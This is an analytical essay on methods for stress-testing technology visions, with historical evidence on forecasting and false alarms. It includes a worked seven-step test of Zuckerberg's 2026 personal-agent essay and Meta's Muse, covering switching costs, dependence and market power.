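The tester could have caught all ten by listing every harm imaginable, but nobody could act on such a list. Whether 32 false alarms are too many depends on how burdensome the precautions are. If one warning in five comes true, and a precaution would fully prevent the harm, the precaution is worthwhile on average when the harm would be more than five times as great as the precaution's burden.

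The pre-mortem experiments and the comparison of AI and human futures wheels don't provide such numbers, because they measured people's confidence or experts' ratings. The closest evidence on harms that actually happened comes from old predictions.

### What experts expected of the internet

Elon University has collected more than 4,000 predictions about the internet that about a thousand people made between 1990 and 1995. Its researchers did not grade them, because they thought it was too soon to judge most of them. Book and Frontani (2002), in *Forecasting the Internet*, studied 244 predictions, mainly from the press of 1993 to 1995, and found most of them too vague to measure. They also looked for omissions, and found that few people had mentioned security or privacy and hardly anyone had expected advertising to become important. People correctly predicted that families would write to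 each other by email, but nobody predicted a second-order effect, the financial crisis of the US Postal Service.

Some people did foresee the loss of privacy. A 1992 paper in Elon University's database warned that computers create a "pervasive and long-lasting information trail" that individuals control less and less. Stewart Baker, whom Book and Frontani quote, expected the biggest threats to privacy to come from what people reveal willingly. These warnings are easy to pick out now, but a reader in 1995 could not have known which of the many predictions to take seriously.

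Elon University and the Pew Research Center, an American polling organization, asked experts in four rounds between 2005 and 2011 what digital life would be like in 2020. *Predicting the Internet* (Vogels, Rainie and Anderson, 2020) compared eight of the predictions with what had happened. The table shows five of them.

| Prediction for 2020 | Experts' answer | What had happened |
|---|---|---|
| The internet makes people more intelligent | 81 percent agreed | Signs of weaker attention, but much easier access to knowledge |
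| The internet makes people much more tolerant | 56 percent disagreed | Growing worry about polarization, and over 1,000 active hate groups in the US |
| Technology firms have to protect users from repressive governments | 51 percent agreed | Some firms helped governments to censor, while others gave dissenters an outlet |
| English displaces some other languages | 57 percent disagreed | Many languages thrived online, but 61 percent of websites used English |
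| Governments and businesses become much more responsive | 72 percent agreed | Customers and citizens had mixed views |

A majority therefore foresaw that the internet would not bring tolerance. The biggest oversight was its effect on people's emotions. Jamais Cascio, a futurist who had argued that the internet would sharpen people's thinking, told Vogels and colleagues that he had "entirely missed" this effect, and that most people doing foresight work had too. They had thought of the internet as a source of information, but people turned out to use it mainly to interact with each other.

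Cascio also described a promise that came true and did harm. Optimists had said the internet would let marginalized groups find one another, and it did, but they had forgotten that some groups are marginalized because they are dangerous. A tester could have found this problem in 2005 by asking who else would benefit if the promise came true.

Christine Boese, who had studied online communities since the 1990s, correctly predicted more polarization but underestimated how far it would spread. She expected it to stay mostly online, where people don't have to face each other, and was greatly surprised when it reached the rest of life.

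This is a lenient test of expert foresight. The experts volunteered, and the survey organizers chose which predictions to revisit and interviewed several people because they had been right. The results show that experts can foresee some social harms ten years ahead, but don't establish how often they do so.

### Predictions that nobody can fail

Pew Research Center's *Digital Life in 2025* (2014) summarizes the answers of 2,558 experts and technology builders in 15 theses, eight hopeful, six worried and one neutral. PBS reports that this was the first of six such surveys in which most participants described as many possible negatives as positives. One security specialist expected dirty tricks on social media to become more common in election campaigns. Tim Bray, a technology industry veteran, expected myth and conspiracy theory to retreat to the "dark corners" of public discussion.

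Most of the theses are hard to score. One is that abuses and abusers will "evolve and scale", but the Pew Research Center didn't say how much abuse would make this true. For a companion report, *AI, Robotics, and the Future of Jobs* (2014), Pew asked experts a question that is easier to score, whether AI and robots would displace more jobs than they created by 2025. Barker, in *Pew Report on the Effect of Technology on Jobs*, reports that 48 percent said yes and 52 percent said no. About half the experts were bound to be wrong, so a government that consulted them would have learned little except to prepare for both outcomes.

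Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center asked experts similar questions about AI in 2026. About 82 percent said that AI would play a significantly larger role in people's lives within ten years. Anyone scoring this forecast in 2036 will first have to decide how large an increase counts as significant.

Researchers have had more success scoring forecasts of technology. According to *Long-term forecasts of military technologies for a 20–30 year horizon*, forecasts from the 1990s for 2020 had an average accuracy of 0.76. Older forecasts did worse. In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations to expect by 2000. According to the futures blog Andy Hinesight, a panel of eight reviewers found that fewer than half had arrived in time. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, looked for systematic tests of long-range forecasts and found only a few, all with serious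 limitations. These forecasts also mostly concern which technologies will be feasible, so their accuracy doesn't show how well people can predict a technology's effects on schools or elections.

### How common are false alarms?

Critics of precaution often say that it leads governments to regulate risks that don't exist. In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner collected 88 alleged examples. They counted a case as a false alarm only if a government had acted and later evidence showed, with high confidence, that the suspected risk did not exist.

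Four of the 88 cases proved to be mistakes: the American response to swine flu in 1976, and measures against saccharin, food irradiation and Southern leaf blight, a corn disease. About a third of the 88 turned out to be real risks, and in another third the evidence was still uncertain. In most of the rest, nobody had regulated anything, or the regulation had replaced one risk with another. The four mistakes cost mainly money, but the swine flu campaign also caused some deaths.

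Hansen and Tickner conclude that people fear false alarms too much. But Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objects that the study's criteria could make even a nonexistent risk count as "real", for example by treating a regulator's deliberately cautious assumptions as facts. If all the uncertain cases proved harmless, the number of false alarms would also rise from four to about 33, or 38 percent of all cases.

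Neither figure measures the share of all precautions that were mistaken, because the study began with accusations rather than a complete list of regulations. Its definition also leaves out alarms that no government acted on, such as the claim that the measles-mumps-rubella vaccine causes autism. That claim still did harm by persuading some parents not to vaccinate their children. A published stress test can do harm in the same way, so stress-testers need to count false alarms even if no law results.

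### Why a detailed future seems likely

Adding a detail to a story cannot make it more probable, but people often judge the longer version to be more likely. Psychologists call this the conjunction fallacy. In an experiment that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1983, one group of professional forecasters estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would both invade Poland and break off relations with the United States. They gave higher estimates than a second group, who considered only the break in relations.

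Multiplication is the usual remedy. If a vision needs five independent assumptions to hold, and each is 80 percent likely, its chance of coming true is

0.8⁵ ≈ 33 percent.

Critics have to do the same calculation. A route to harm with five steps, each 80 percent likely once the previous one has happened, also has about a 33 percent chance of happening. If the route begins only when the vision succeeds, the chance of both is about 11 percent. But the benefits also depend on the vision succeeding, so anyone weighing the harm against them should use the 33 percent figure.

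Multiplying the probabilities can also mislead. If the vision's five assumptions, each 80 percent likely, tend to hold or fail together, the vision's chance could be as high as 80 percent. If each fails in a different fifth of possible futures, one always fails and the chance is zero. Splitting the story into more steps can also make any outcome look improbable, since ten steps at 80 percent each give only 11 percent. Some of those steps should be close to 100 percent, because earlier steps nearly guarantee them.

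Simply imagining an event often makes it seem more likely. Montgomery and Nelson (2020) warn in *The Rise of the Futurists* that planners who explore one scenario come to overestimate its probability, and that frightening scenarios can make people ignore probability altogether. By one count they cite, 90 percent of RAND's nuclear war scenarios in 1960 began with a surprise attack on the United States, which was very unlikely. Planning for such attacks encouraged governments to keep weapons ready for immediate launch, which made an accidental war more likely.

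The opposite mistake is to treat a small probability as zero. Before September 11, 2001, American agencies had warnings that terrorists might use aircraft as weapons, but did not act on them because they considered the plot highly unlikely.

Montgomery and Nelson advise writers to avoid heroic assumptions about technology, including machine-learning methods that do not exist yet. This keeps scenarios sober, but it would have been poor advice in 2020 for anyone studying AI's effect on mathematics. AI that solves famous open problems would have counted as a heroic assumption then, and by 2026 mathematicians were dealing with its consequences. Testers can reduce the risk of excluding such capabilities by assuming them for the sake of argument, as a stress test does, while still being strict about each step from the capability to the harm.

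Groups of like-minded experts have a further problem, which is that they make the same mistakes. If r is the correlation between any two experts' errors, then

number of independent experts they are worth = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r).

With 100 experts and a correlation of 0.5, this is 100 / 50.5, or about two. Another hundred people from the same field would add almost nothing, while a few who make different mistakes could add a lot. The AI models that drew futures wheels shared an error, because they all left out the environment. Including outsiders may also reduce accuracy less than one would expect. Book and Frontani cite research in which high school seniors were as good as industry experts and academics at predicting whether a technology would succeed.

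### Objections that fit any reform

The economist Albert Hirschman gave critics of progress a reason to doubt their own arguments. In *The Rhetoric of Reaction* (1991), he described three arguments that opponents used against civil rights, universal suffrage and the welfare state. The perversity argument is that a reform will worsen the problem it is meant to solve, the futility argument is that it will change nothing important, and the jeopardy argument is that it will endanger something valuable people already have.

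All three are easy to produce for AI tutors. A critic can say that students will learn less because the tutor does their thinking, that rich families will buy better tutors and stay ahead, and that schools will lose their teachers. Any of these could be true, but a critic can make such objections without knowing anything about tutors, and earlier critics could have said much the same about textbooks. One check is to apply the objection to a reform that turned out well. If it fits equally well, the tester needs evidence specific to the new case, such as the size of the effect and an observation that would show it isn't happening. The case against the tomato harvester meets this standard because it includes an account of which farms would disappear and why.

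Hirschman found matching habits among reformers. They tend to assume that all good reforms support one another, that disaster will follow if they don't act, and that history is on their side. Amodei makes all three assumptions to some degree in his essays, including when he claims that the development of AI is inevitable, so Hirschman's criticism applies to optimistic visions as well as to their critics.

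The reversal test, from a 2006 article by the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord, poses another challenge. It is meant to detect status quo bias, an unjustified preference for things as they are. Suppose someone objects to lifespans of 150 years because old leaders would stay in power. Under the test, the critic must say whether shorter lives than today's would be better. If the critic says no, they should explain why the present lifespan happens to be about right.

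There may be a good reason to keep lifespans as they are, since pensions and careers are built around them and a change in either direction would be disruptive. Bostrom and Ord propose a second test for this argument. In it, a pollutant is about to shorten everyone's life by ten years, a drug cancels the effect, and the pollutant then disappears. If people kept taking the drug, they would live ten years longer than now. A critic who would let them keep taking it, despite the disruption, can't object to ten extra years because of disruption alone.

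The reversal test works best for things that can go up or down, like lifespan or income. It is less useful against worries about lock-in, which are about whether people could undo a change. Someone can accept that the present is far from ideal and still refuse to replace it with something permanent.

Delay also has victims. Suppose a new treatment would save 100,000 lives a year, and a review of its side effects holds it up for six months. The review costs 50,000 lives, and it is worth that only if

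chance that it prevents a disaster × lives lost in the disaster > 50,000.

If the disaster would kill a million people, the review needs more than a 5 percent chance of preventing it. As advocates of fast approval point out, regulators often overlook deaths caused by delay because nobody can name the patients who would have lived. But most methods in this field take hours or weeks, and people can use them while the research continues. The large losses come from the precautions that follow, so testers should apply this calculation to those.

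### How far ahead can anyone look?

In *Anticipatory AI Ethics*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the philosopher Seth Lazar defends trying to identify ethical problems before a technology causes them. Critics say this work spreads the AI companies' hype, distracts from present harms and rests on bad predictions. Lazar accepts much of the last criticism. For instance, some writers expected AI-generated content to destroy democratic institutions by itself, and others expected search and social media to trap everyone among people who agree with them. Both groups reasoned from what a technology could do and paid too little attention to how people would use it.

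Lazar proposes that researchers identify features of a system that would make particular harms or benefits more likely in society as it is, and stop predicting how the world will turn out overall. They would also stay within a "technological horizon", the range of futures that people can understand reasonably well from what they know about present AI and institutions.

Lazar cites biased algorithms as evidence that foresight can change outcomes. Researchers showed early that machine learning could discriminate against minorities, proposed ways to reduce the bias and argued against using systems that couldn't be fixed. The harm so far has been smaller than their work might have led people to fear, and Lazar credits the warnings. This is plausible, but companies may also have adopted such systems more slowly than expected for other reasons. It is therefore hard to tell whether the warnings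 prevented harm or overestimated it, which is the problem Merton's self-defeating predictions create when assessing any warning.

Lazar thinks transformative AI will probably arrive in the foreseeable future, though he calls this a matter for debate. If it arrives within a decade, it will probably resemble today's systems, come from today's leading companies and enter a broadly familiar society. He is more doubtful about predicting the results of unlimited scientific progress, which he compares to guessing the results of infinite wishes.

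The assumption about society is the weak point, because a successful vision changes the institutions on which the analysis depends. A tester can say quite a lot about the first AI tutors in today's schools, but much less about children whose own teachers grew up with AI. Lazar recommends explaining how society would get from its present structures to new ones, rather than only describing the new ones. A tester's confidence should therefore fall with each change in institutions, even if only a few years have passed. Claims about arrangements that last for centuries are far beyond what these methods can reliably assess. Such claims can show that a danger is possible, but nobody should attach a precise probability to them.

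### Could forecasters keep score?

A conditional forecast gives the probability of one event if another happens, so it suits stress tests. A forecaster might estimate the chance that a district will have fewer than 800 qualified teachers in 2032 if most of its students use AI tutors by 2029. Once the answer is known, a common way to score the forecast is

score = (probability − outcome)²,

where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, and lower scores are better. A forecast of 70 percent scores 0.09 if the shortage occurs and 0.49 if it doesn't.

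A conditional forecast can be scored only if its condition occurs, so if 100 questions each have a condition that is 20 percent likely, only about 20 can be scored. A forecast of teacher shortages in districts that buy AI tutors also doesn't show that the tutors cause the shortages, because districts already losing teachers may be the most eager to buy them. Forecasters can also estimate the chance of a shortage without tutors, but the difference between the two estimates could still reflect the kind of district that buys them. If a state chose by lottery which districts got tutors first, the difference would measure the tutors' effect.

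A good forecaster may also get a bad score if the district responds to the forecast by training more teachers. The question should therefore specify the district's response, for example by asking what will happen if the district buys tutors and doesn't pay for more training places.

AI could make such forecasts cheap enough to attach to every item on a long list of harms. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* reports a statistical tie between ten professional forecasters and the ten best AI systems on the forecasting site Metaculus. But the questions ran from May to August 2026, and skill over a few months may not carry over to social changes that take decades. Human and AI forecasters are both better suited to predicting early signs, such as applications for teacher training, than the final harm.

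Researchers could test these methods over longer periods without waiting by training an AI model only on text written before 1995. They could then ask it to trace the consequences of a successful internet and compare its answers with what happened. People would still have to agree on which harms the internet caused, and they should list those harms before seeing the model's answers.

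## How would one vision be tested from start to finish?

*The Future is for Everyone* is a good vision to test in full because it makes specific promises and Meta released a product based on one of them within a month. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, published the essay on August 10, 2026. He promises everyone a personal AI agent that "understands you, your goals, and everything you care about" and works around the clock on its user's health, career, finances and relationships. Meta launched a first version, Muse, on September 8. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* that Muse can fill out forms and negotiate for its users, who at first had to be adults in the United States.

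### The case for an agent for everyone

Zuckerberg thinks the greatest danger is that a few companies, governments or AI systems will control superintelligence. He doesn't believe in a single benevolent system, because people want incompatible things and the system would have to favor some of them. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, he argues, that person could win in court even when they were wrong, but if everyone had one, trials would be fairer than they are now. He applies the same reasoning to cybersecurity and business, and concludes that people are safest when many agents with different goals check one another. He takes alignment to mean that an agent pursues its user's goals instead of its maker's values, within legal and safety limits.

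The essay responds to the usual objections. On privacy, Zuckerberg promises a mode that even Meta cannot see into, similar to WhatsApp's encrypted messages. On jobs, he argues that computing power will always be limited, so a company that uses it to replace a worker gives up the chance to invent something with it. If the invention would be worth more, the worker keeps the job. The argument holds only if there is always an invention worth more than the wage that automation would save. He also expects agents to teach people new skills, perhaps faster than automation makes the old ones useless. He expects companies to become smaller but more numerous.

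On misuse, he wants police and other defenders to have more computing power than attackers, and AI companies to show the government new models before training ends. He would rather control dangerous materials than scientific knowledge. For AI that improves itself, he hopes several companies will develop it around the same time, and he wants people to direct most of the world's computing power toward their own goals. Meta's independent directors will approve the safety criteria for new models and check each release against them.

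### Steps one and two: the promise and its assumptions

The test has seven steps: extract the promise and its mechanism, list the critical assumptions, write the success story in stages, assume failure and explain it, trace second-order effects, vary the incentives and futures, and set signposts for a revised vision. The example here uses invented dates and numbers and follows only the promise of a personal agent. A real test would need a group of people, including some who don't want an agent.

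The checkable version of the promise is that by 2036 anyone can have an agent that gets them better results than they could get alone. The mechanism starts with the agent learning what its user wants. Meta's *Introducing Muse* describes Muse as learning from conversations and "getting sharper along the way". The agent then acts through the user's accounts. People keep agents that serve them well and drop the others, so companies have to build agents that serve their users.

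One critical assumption is that access to the same AI gives people roughly equal power. The lawyer example depends on this assumption, but Zuckerberg also plans to sell extra computing power by auction. His argument about crime relies on defenders getting "significantly more intelligence from the same models" because they have more computing power. If extra computing power lets the police outwit a criminal, it would also let a rich landlord's agent outwit a tenant's.

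The vision also assumes that people wouldn't use an agent that served them badly. Zuckerberg reasons that if billions of people use and scrutinize these agents, developers must have solved alignment with individuals' interests. But in Sharma and colleagues' study of Claude conversations, users rated the riskier conversations more highly than average, so popularity is weak evidence that an AI serves people well, especially if users can't easily leave.

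The privacy promise also conflicts with a safety promise. Zuckerberg wants AI companies to help the police identify people who misuse their systems, but Meta can't help if it can't see how people use its AI.

### Step three: the success story

In 2027, agents mostly do errands. ABC News' *What to know about Meta's Muse AI agent* (2026) reports that one user had Muse find and cancel forgotten subscriptions, and another had it negotiate a lower internet bill. By 2030, half of American adults have an agent, the private mode works, and agents choose insurance and arrange care for elderly parents. By 2033, nearly all requests to companies and city offices come from agents, so the companies and offices close their phone lines and counters. In 2036, people are healthier and have several more free hours a week, and most haven't disputed a bill or planned a trip in years.

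Scenario scrutiny requires every actor to respond along the way, and Amazon already has. According to ABC News, it denied Muse access to its website and told users that "unauthorized AI" violates its terms. In the story, Amazon and other large sellers eventually admit agents whose makers sign an agreement with them. Meta can negotiate such an agreement, but a small company or someone running a free model at home can't. By 2030 only a few companies offer an agent that can do everything, even though anyone can download a good model.

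### Step four: assume failure

The premise of the pre-mortem is that it is 2036, every agent has done what its user asked, and most users wish they had never started using one. One likely cause is dependence. The programmers who learned less when AI helped them were trying to learn one library, but a personal agent would do a little of everything, so people who have had one since they were 18 might never have learned to compare insurance policies or argue with a landlord.

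Some of the lost tasks may also have been worth doing. Zuckerberg's agent plans recipes for him to bake with his daughter, orders the ingredients and makes suggestions as they bake. The sociologist Sherry Turkle told Fortune (2026) that agents like this would "delegate things that other people savor". The loss depends on the person, since someone who hates choosing recipes loses nothing by delegating that task.

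A less obvious cause is that the agent knows its user's goals too well. Suppose a woman of 25 tells her agent that she wants to become a surgeon. The agent finds her courses, declines invitations that would interrupt her studies and filters out messages about other careers. At 35 she is a surgeon, but she has seen little in those ten years that could have changed her mind. The agent has served her goal but also made her less likely to revise it. In STPA's terms, the agent may be acting on an outdated picture of what she wants.

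A second pre-mortem assumes that the remedies worked. A perfectly private mode would protect users from Meta and the government, but it would also stop researchers from reading conversations, as Sharma and colleagues did, to find out how many people can't function without AI. Widespread dependence would then be harder to notice.

### Step five: effects on everyone in between

A futures wheel with the agent in the middle soon reaches the people and organizations that stand between a person and large institutions. *Zuckerberg Proposes to Transform the Customer Journey with Personal AI Agents* (Roche, 2026) describes agents that filter messages from brands and assess their offers. A small shop would then have to pass the agent's screening before any customer heard of it. Consumer groups could weaken too. If an agent quietly gets its user a refund for a faulty product, the user has no reason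 to complain in public, and people without agents may never learn they could get one too.

The internet bill shows how a benefit can shrink as more people get it. Suppose every customer of an internet company pays $60 a month, and an agent can always negotiate $10 off the list price. The company raises the list price to keep its average revenue at $60. If s is the share of customers with agents, then

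list price = 60 + 10s, and price with an agent = 50 + 10s.

When 5 percent of customers have agents, those customers pay $50.50 and everyone else pays $60.50. At 80 percent, they pay $58 and the others pay $68. Once everyone has an agent, everyone pays $60, the same as before anyone had one, but anyone who gave theirs up would pay $70.

Competition could prevent this where customers have several internet companies to choose from. Agents can also compare those companies and switch to a cheaper one, which would push prices down. The calculation is for a place with only one or two companies.

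Switching between agents may be harder. Suppose an agent saves its user one hour a week in the first year and one more in each following year as it gets to know them, up to five hours a week from the fifth year on. Anyone who switches to an equally good agent starts again at one hour. The cost of switching is

weekly hours lost, added up over the years × 52 × value of an hour.

After four years with the old agent, a user who switched would lose four hours a week in the first year, then three, two and one in the following years. At $20 an hour, the total loss would be 10 × 52 × $20 = $10,400. If the new agent could use the old one's records and start by saving four hours a week, the user would lose one hour a week for a year.

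| Time with the old agent | Hours lost by switching | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 208 | $4,160 |
| Two years | 364 | $7,280 |
| Four years or more | 520 | $10,400 |
| Four years or more, if the records move too | 52 | $1,040 |

### Step six: other incentives and other futures

PPC Land observes that Zuckerberg's essay never mentions advertising. *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent that books, buys and negotiates* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Meta has since promised to keep conversations with Muse away from advertising. *Meta's new motto* (Fried, 2026) calls the emphasis on privacy a major shift for a company built on customer data. A tester can accept the promise and still ask what would happen if it lapsed, or if another company never made it.

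IT168's *Meta推出个人AI代理Muse* (2026), a Chinese trade report, lists a free version of Muse and paid plans at $20 and $100 a month. Suppose someone has used the $20 plan for four years and expects to use an agent for another ten. Over those ten years, the $10,400 cost of switching comes to $1,040 a year, or about $87 a month. The company could raise the price to about $107 a month before the user would gain by leaving.

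It could also take money from sellers. If the agent steers a user who spends $30,000 a year toward purchases that are 2 percent worse value, the user loses $600 a year. That is less than the cost of leaving, so the user might stay even after discovering the bias. For 100 million such users, the loss would be $60 billion a year.

| | Records stay with the company | Records move with the user |
|---|---|---|
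| The company earns money only from subscriptions | It can charge about $87 a month extra before leaving pays | It can charge about $9 a month extra |
| Sellers pay for recommendations | The user loses $600 a year, but leaving costs more | Leaving pays once the user notices the bias |

The result also depends on how good AI becomes. If a new agent could learn enough from a user's old messages to catch up within four weeks, the user would lose at most 16 hours, worth $320, by switching. The trap is therefore worst if agents are very useful but slow to learn about a new user. A rival company could also pay people to switch, as phone companies do, though it would have to recover the money from them later.

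### Step seven: signposts and a revised promise

Since nobody can read conversations in the private mode, the signposts have to come from volunteers. Each year, independent testers could move 1,000 volunteers to another company's agent and measure how long the new agent takes to become as useful as the old one. They could also ask the same people to dispute a bill and renew a prescription without an agent. If many fail, the testers should record whether the volunteers didn't know how or the business they were dealing with no longer offered a way to do it. A third signpost is the difference between what people with and without agents pay for the same service.

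If new agents take longer than a month to catch up, a rule could require Meta to open its records to rivals before adding features. Under Zuckerberg's plan, Meta's independent directors approve the criteria for releasing models, and those criteria could include such a rule. But the essay concedes that Meta is a "founder-controlled company", so a regulator or consumer group should run the tests.

The revised promise is that everyone can have a capable agent, switch to another within a month without losing what the first one learned, and still use essential services without an agent.

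In the results table, high confidence means the problem follows from the essay's own text. Medium means there is related evidence or a clear incentive, and low means only that the story is plausible.

| Result | Confidence | Change that would reduce the harm |
|---|---|---|
| People with more computing power have stronger agents, so equal access doesn't give them equal power | High | Give both sides in a court case the same amount of computing power |
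| Meta can't report misuse in a mode it can't see into | High | Check risky actions, such as orders for dangerous materials, where they take effect |
| Wide use doesn't prove that agents serve their users | High | Test agents' advice independently, and make leaving easy |
| Users forget or never learn how to manage their own affairs | Medium | Let users choose tasks that the agent will teach but not do |
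| Large sellers decide which agents are useful | Medium | Require essential services to accept any safe agent that a user authorizes |
| People without agents pay more or can't get help | Medium | Keep a human contact and offer everyone the same price |
| The cost of switching protects high prices or biased advice | Medium | Make records portable and ban payments for recommendations |
| An agent holds its user to old goals | Low | Have goals expire unless the user renews them |

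### What published critics found

Some critics reached similar conclusions without a formal procedure. In *No Zuckerberg, The Future is Not Just For Individuals*, Brandtzaeg (2026), a professor of media innovation at the University of Oslo, argues that people who can ask an agent for everything will need acquaintances and colleagues less. Brandtzaeg calls this "AI individualism" and thinks it could weaken the ties that hold a society together, though an agent could also be a lifeline for someone isolated. Brandtzaeg also points out that auctions favor people with money over people in need, and that power can look widely spread while a few companies control the infrastructure.

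The seven steps added detail that someone could act on. Brandtzaeg's warning about infrastructure is general, whereas the success story describes a specific way for a few companies to keep control, through agreements with large sellers. The arithmetic also suggests that portable records could cut the cost of leaving by 90 percent, but it uses invented values, and a real test would need measured ones.

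The procedure missed much of what the other critics noticed, partly because it began with the essay instead of its author's record. Brendan Luyt, writing for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, recalls that in 2015 Zuckerberg defended subsidized Facebook access for developing countries as a way to give everyone useful tools and information. Luyt thinks Facebook benefited most. United Nations investigators later documented Facebook's role in spreading hate speech in Myanmar. Luyt questions whether access to superintelligence is good in itself, and whether a company can simply supply it to "everyone". The illustration followed a user who spends $30,000 a year and can choose between agents, so it didn't cover a country where one company's free agent might be the only one most people could afford.

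Rebecca Bellan, a reporter at the technology news site TechCrunch, also looks to the past in *Why people aren't buying Mark Zuckerberg’s AI future* (2026). She recalls Zuckerberg's earlier promise that everyone would have a social network for talking to friends. "We have ragebaiting and advertisements, and not connection," she says. The Week's *Meta* (2026) quotes another TechCrunch writer, Russell Brandom, who considers the harm done by Facebook a central reason for today's anxiety about AI. Billions of people did get the network, so it is a precedent for a promise of access that came true with bad effects. A company's record doesn't prove that its next product will do harm, but a tester should have looked for such a precedent before writing the success story.

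In *Mark Zuckerberg's race to the bottom*, published in The Argument, Kobe Yank-Jacobs (2026) describes a harm that affects people who never use Meta's agent. In September, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all called for "pacing" AI development, while Zuckerberg argued that markets already give companies enough reason to keep their products under control. Yank-Jacobs warns that Meta's models are now good enough to put pressure on its rivals. If Meta gains customers by releasing models quickly, more careful companies may fall behind and lower their standards. The illustration missed this harm because it followed one promise and one user. A tabletop exercise with a player for each AI company could have found it.

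Yank-Jacobs also notes that Meta is one of five companies that own two-thirds of the world's computing power. That makes Zuckerberg's first assumption look even weaker, because he counts on individuals to balance companies like his while leaving the supply of computing power with those companies.

Assuming success also leaves the essay's factual claims unchecked. Illingworth (2026), in *Meta Says The Future of AI Is For Everyone (It Isn't)*, found no citations in the essay. For example, Zuckerberg writes without a source that teachers in a Louisiana parish received $50,000 bonuses because of tax revenue from Meta's data center. Before using this claim as evidence that other communities will benefit, a tester should check that it is true and ask how many teachers received a bonus and whether the revenue will last.

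### Where the vision did well

Zuckerberg's case against a single, central superintelligence held up best. Brandtzaeg agrees that such a system would make authoritarian control much easier. If a government or company tried to seize power, people with their own capable agents could more easily notice and organize against it. Forethought's report on AI-enabled coups recommends that several bodies have access to powerful AI for a similar reason. The private mode would also help, since organizers need to talk without the government listening.

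Open models also did well. Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) reports that Meta said it would release the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of Muse Glimmer and a version of its larger Muse Spark 1.2. Fight for the Future (2026), a campaign group that says it has worked to destroy Meta's business model, calls the essay self-serving but agrees with Zuckerberg about open-source AI. A user whose agent became expensive or biased could instead run one built on an open model, which its maker couldn't later change or withdraw. This would be a real alternative only if the user could take the old agent's records along and if shops, banks and public offices accepted the new agent.
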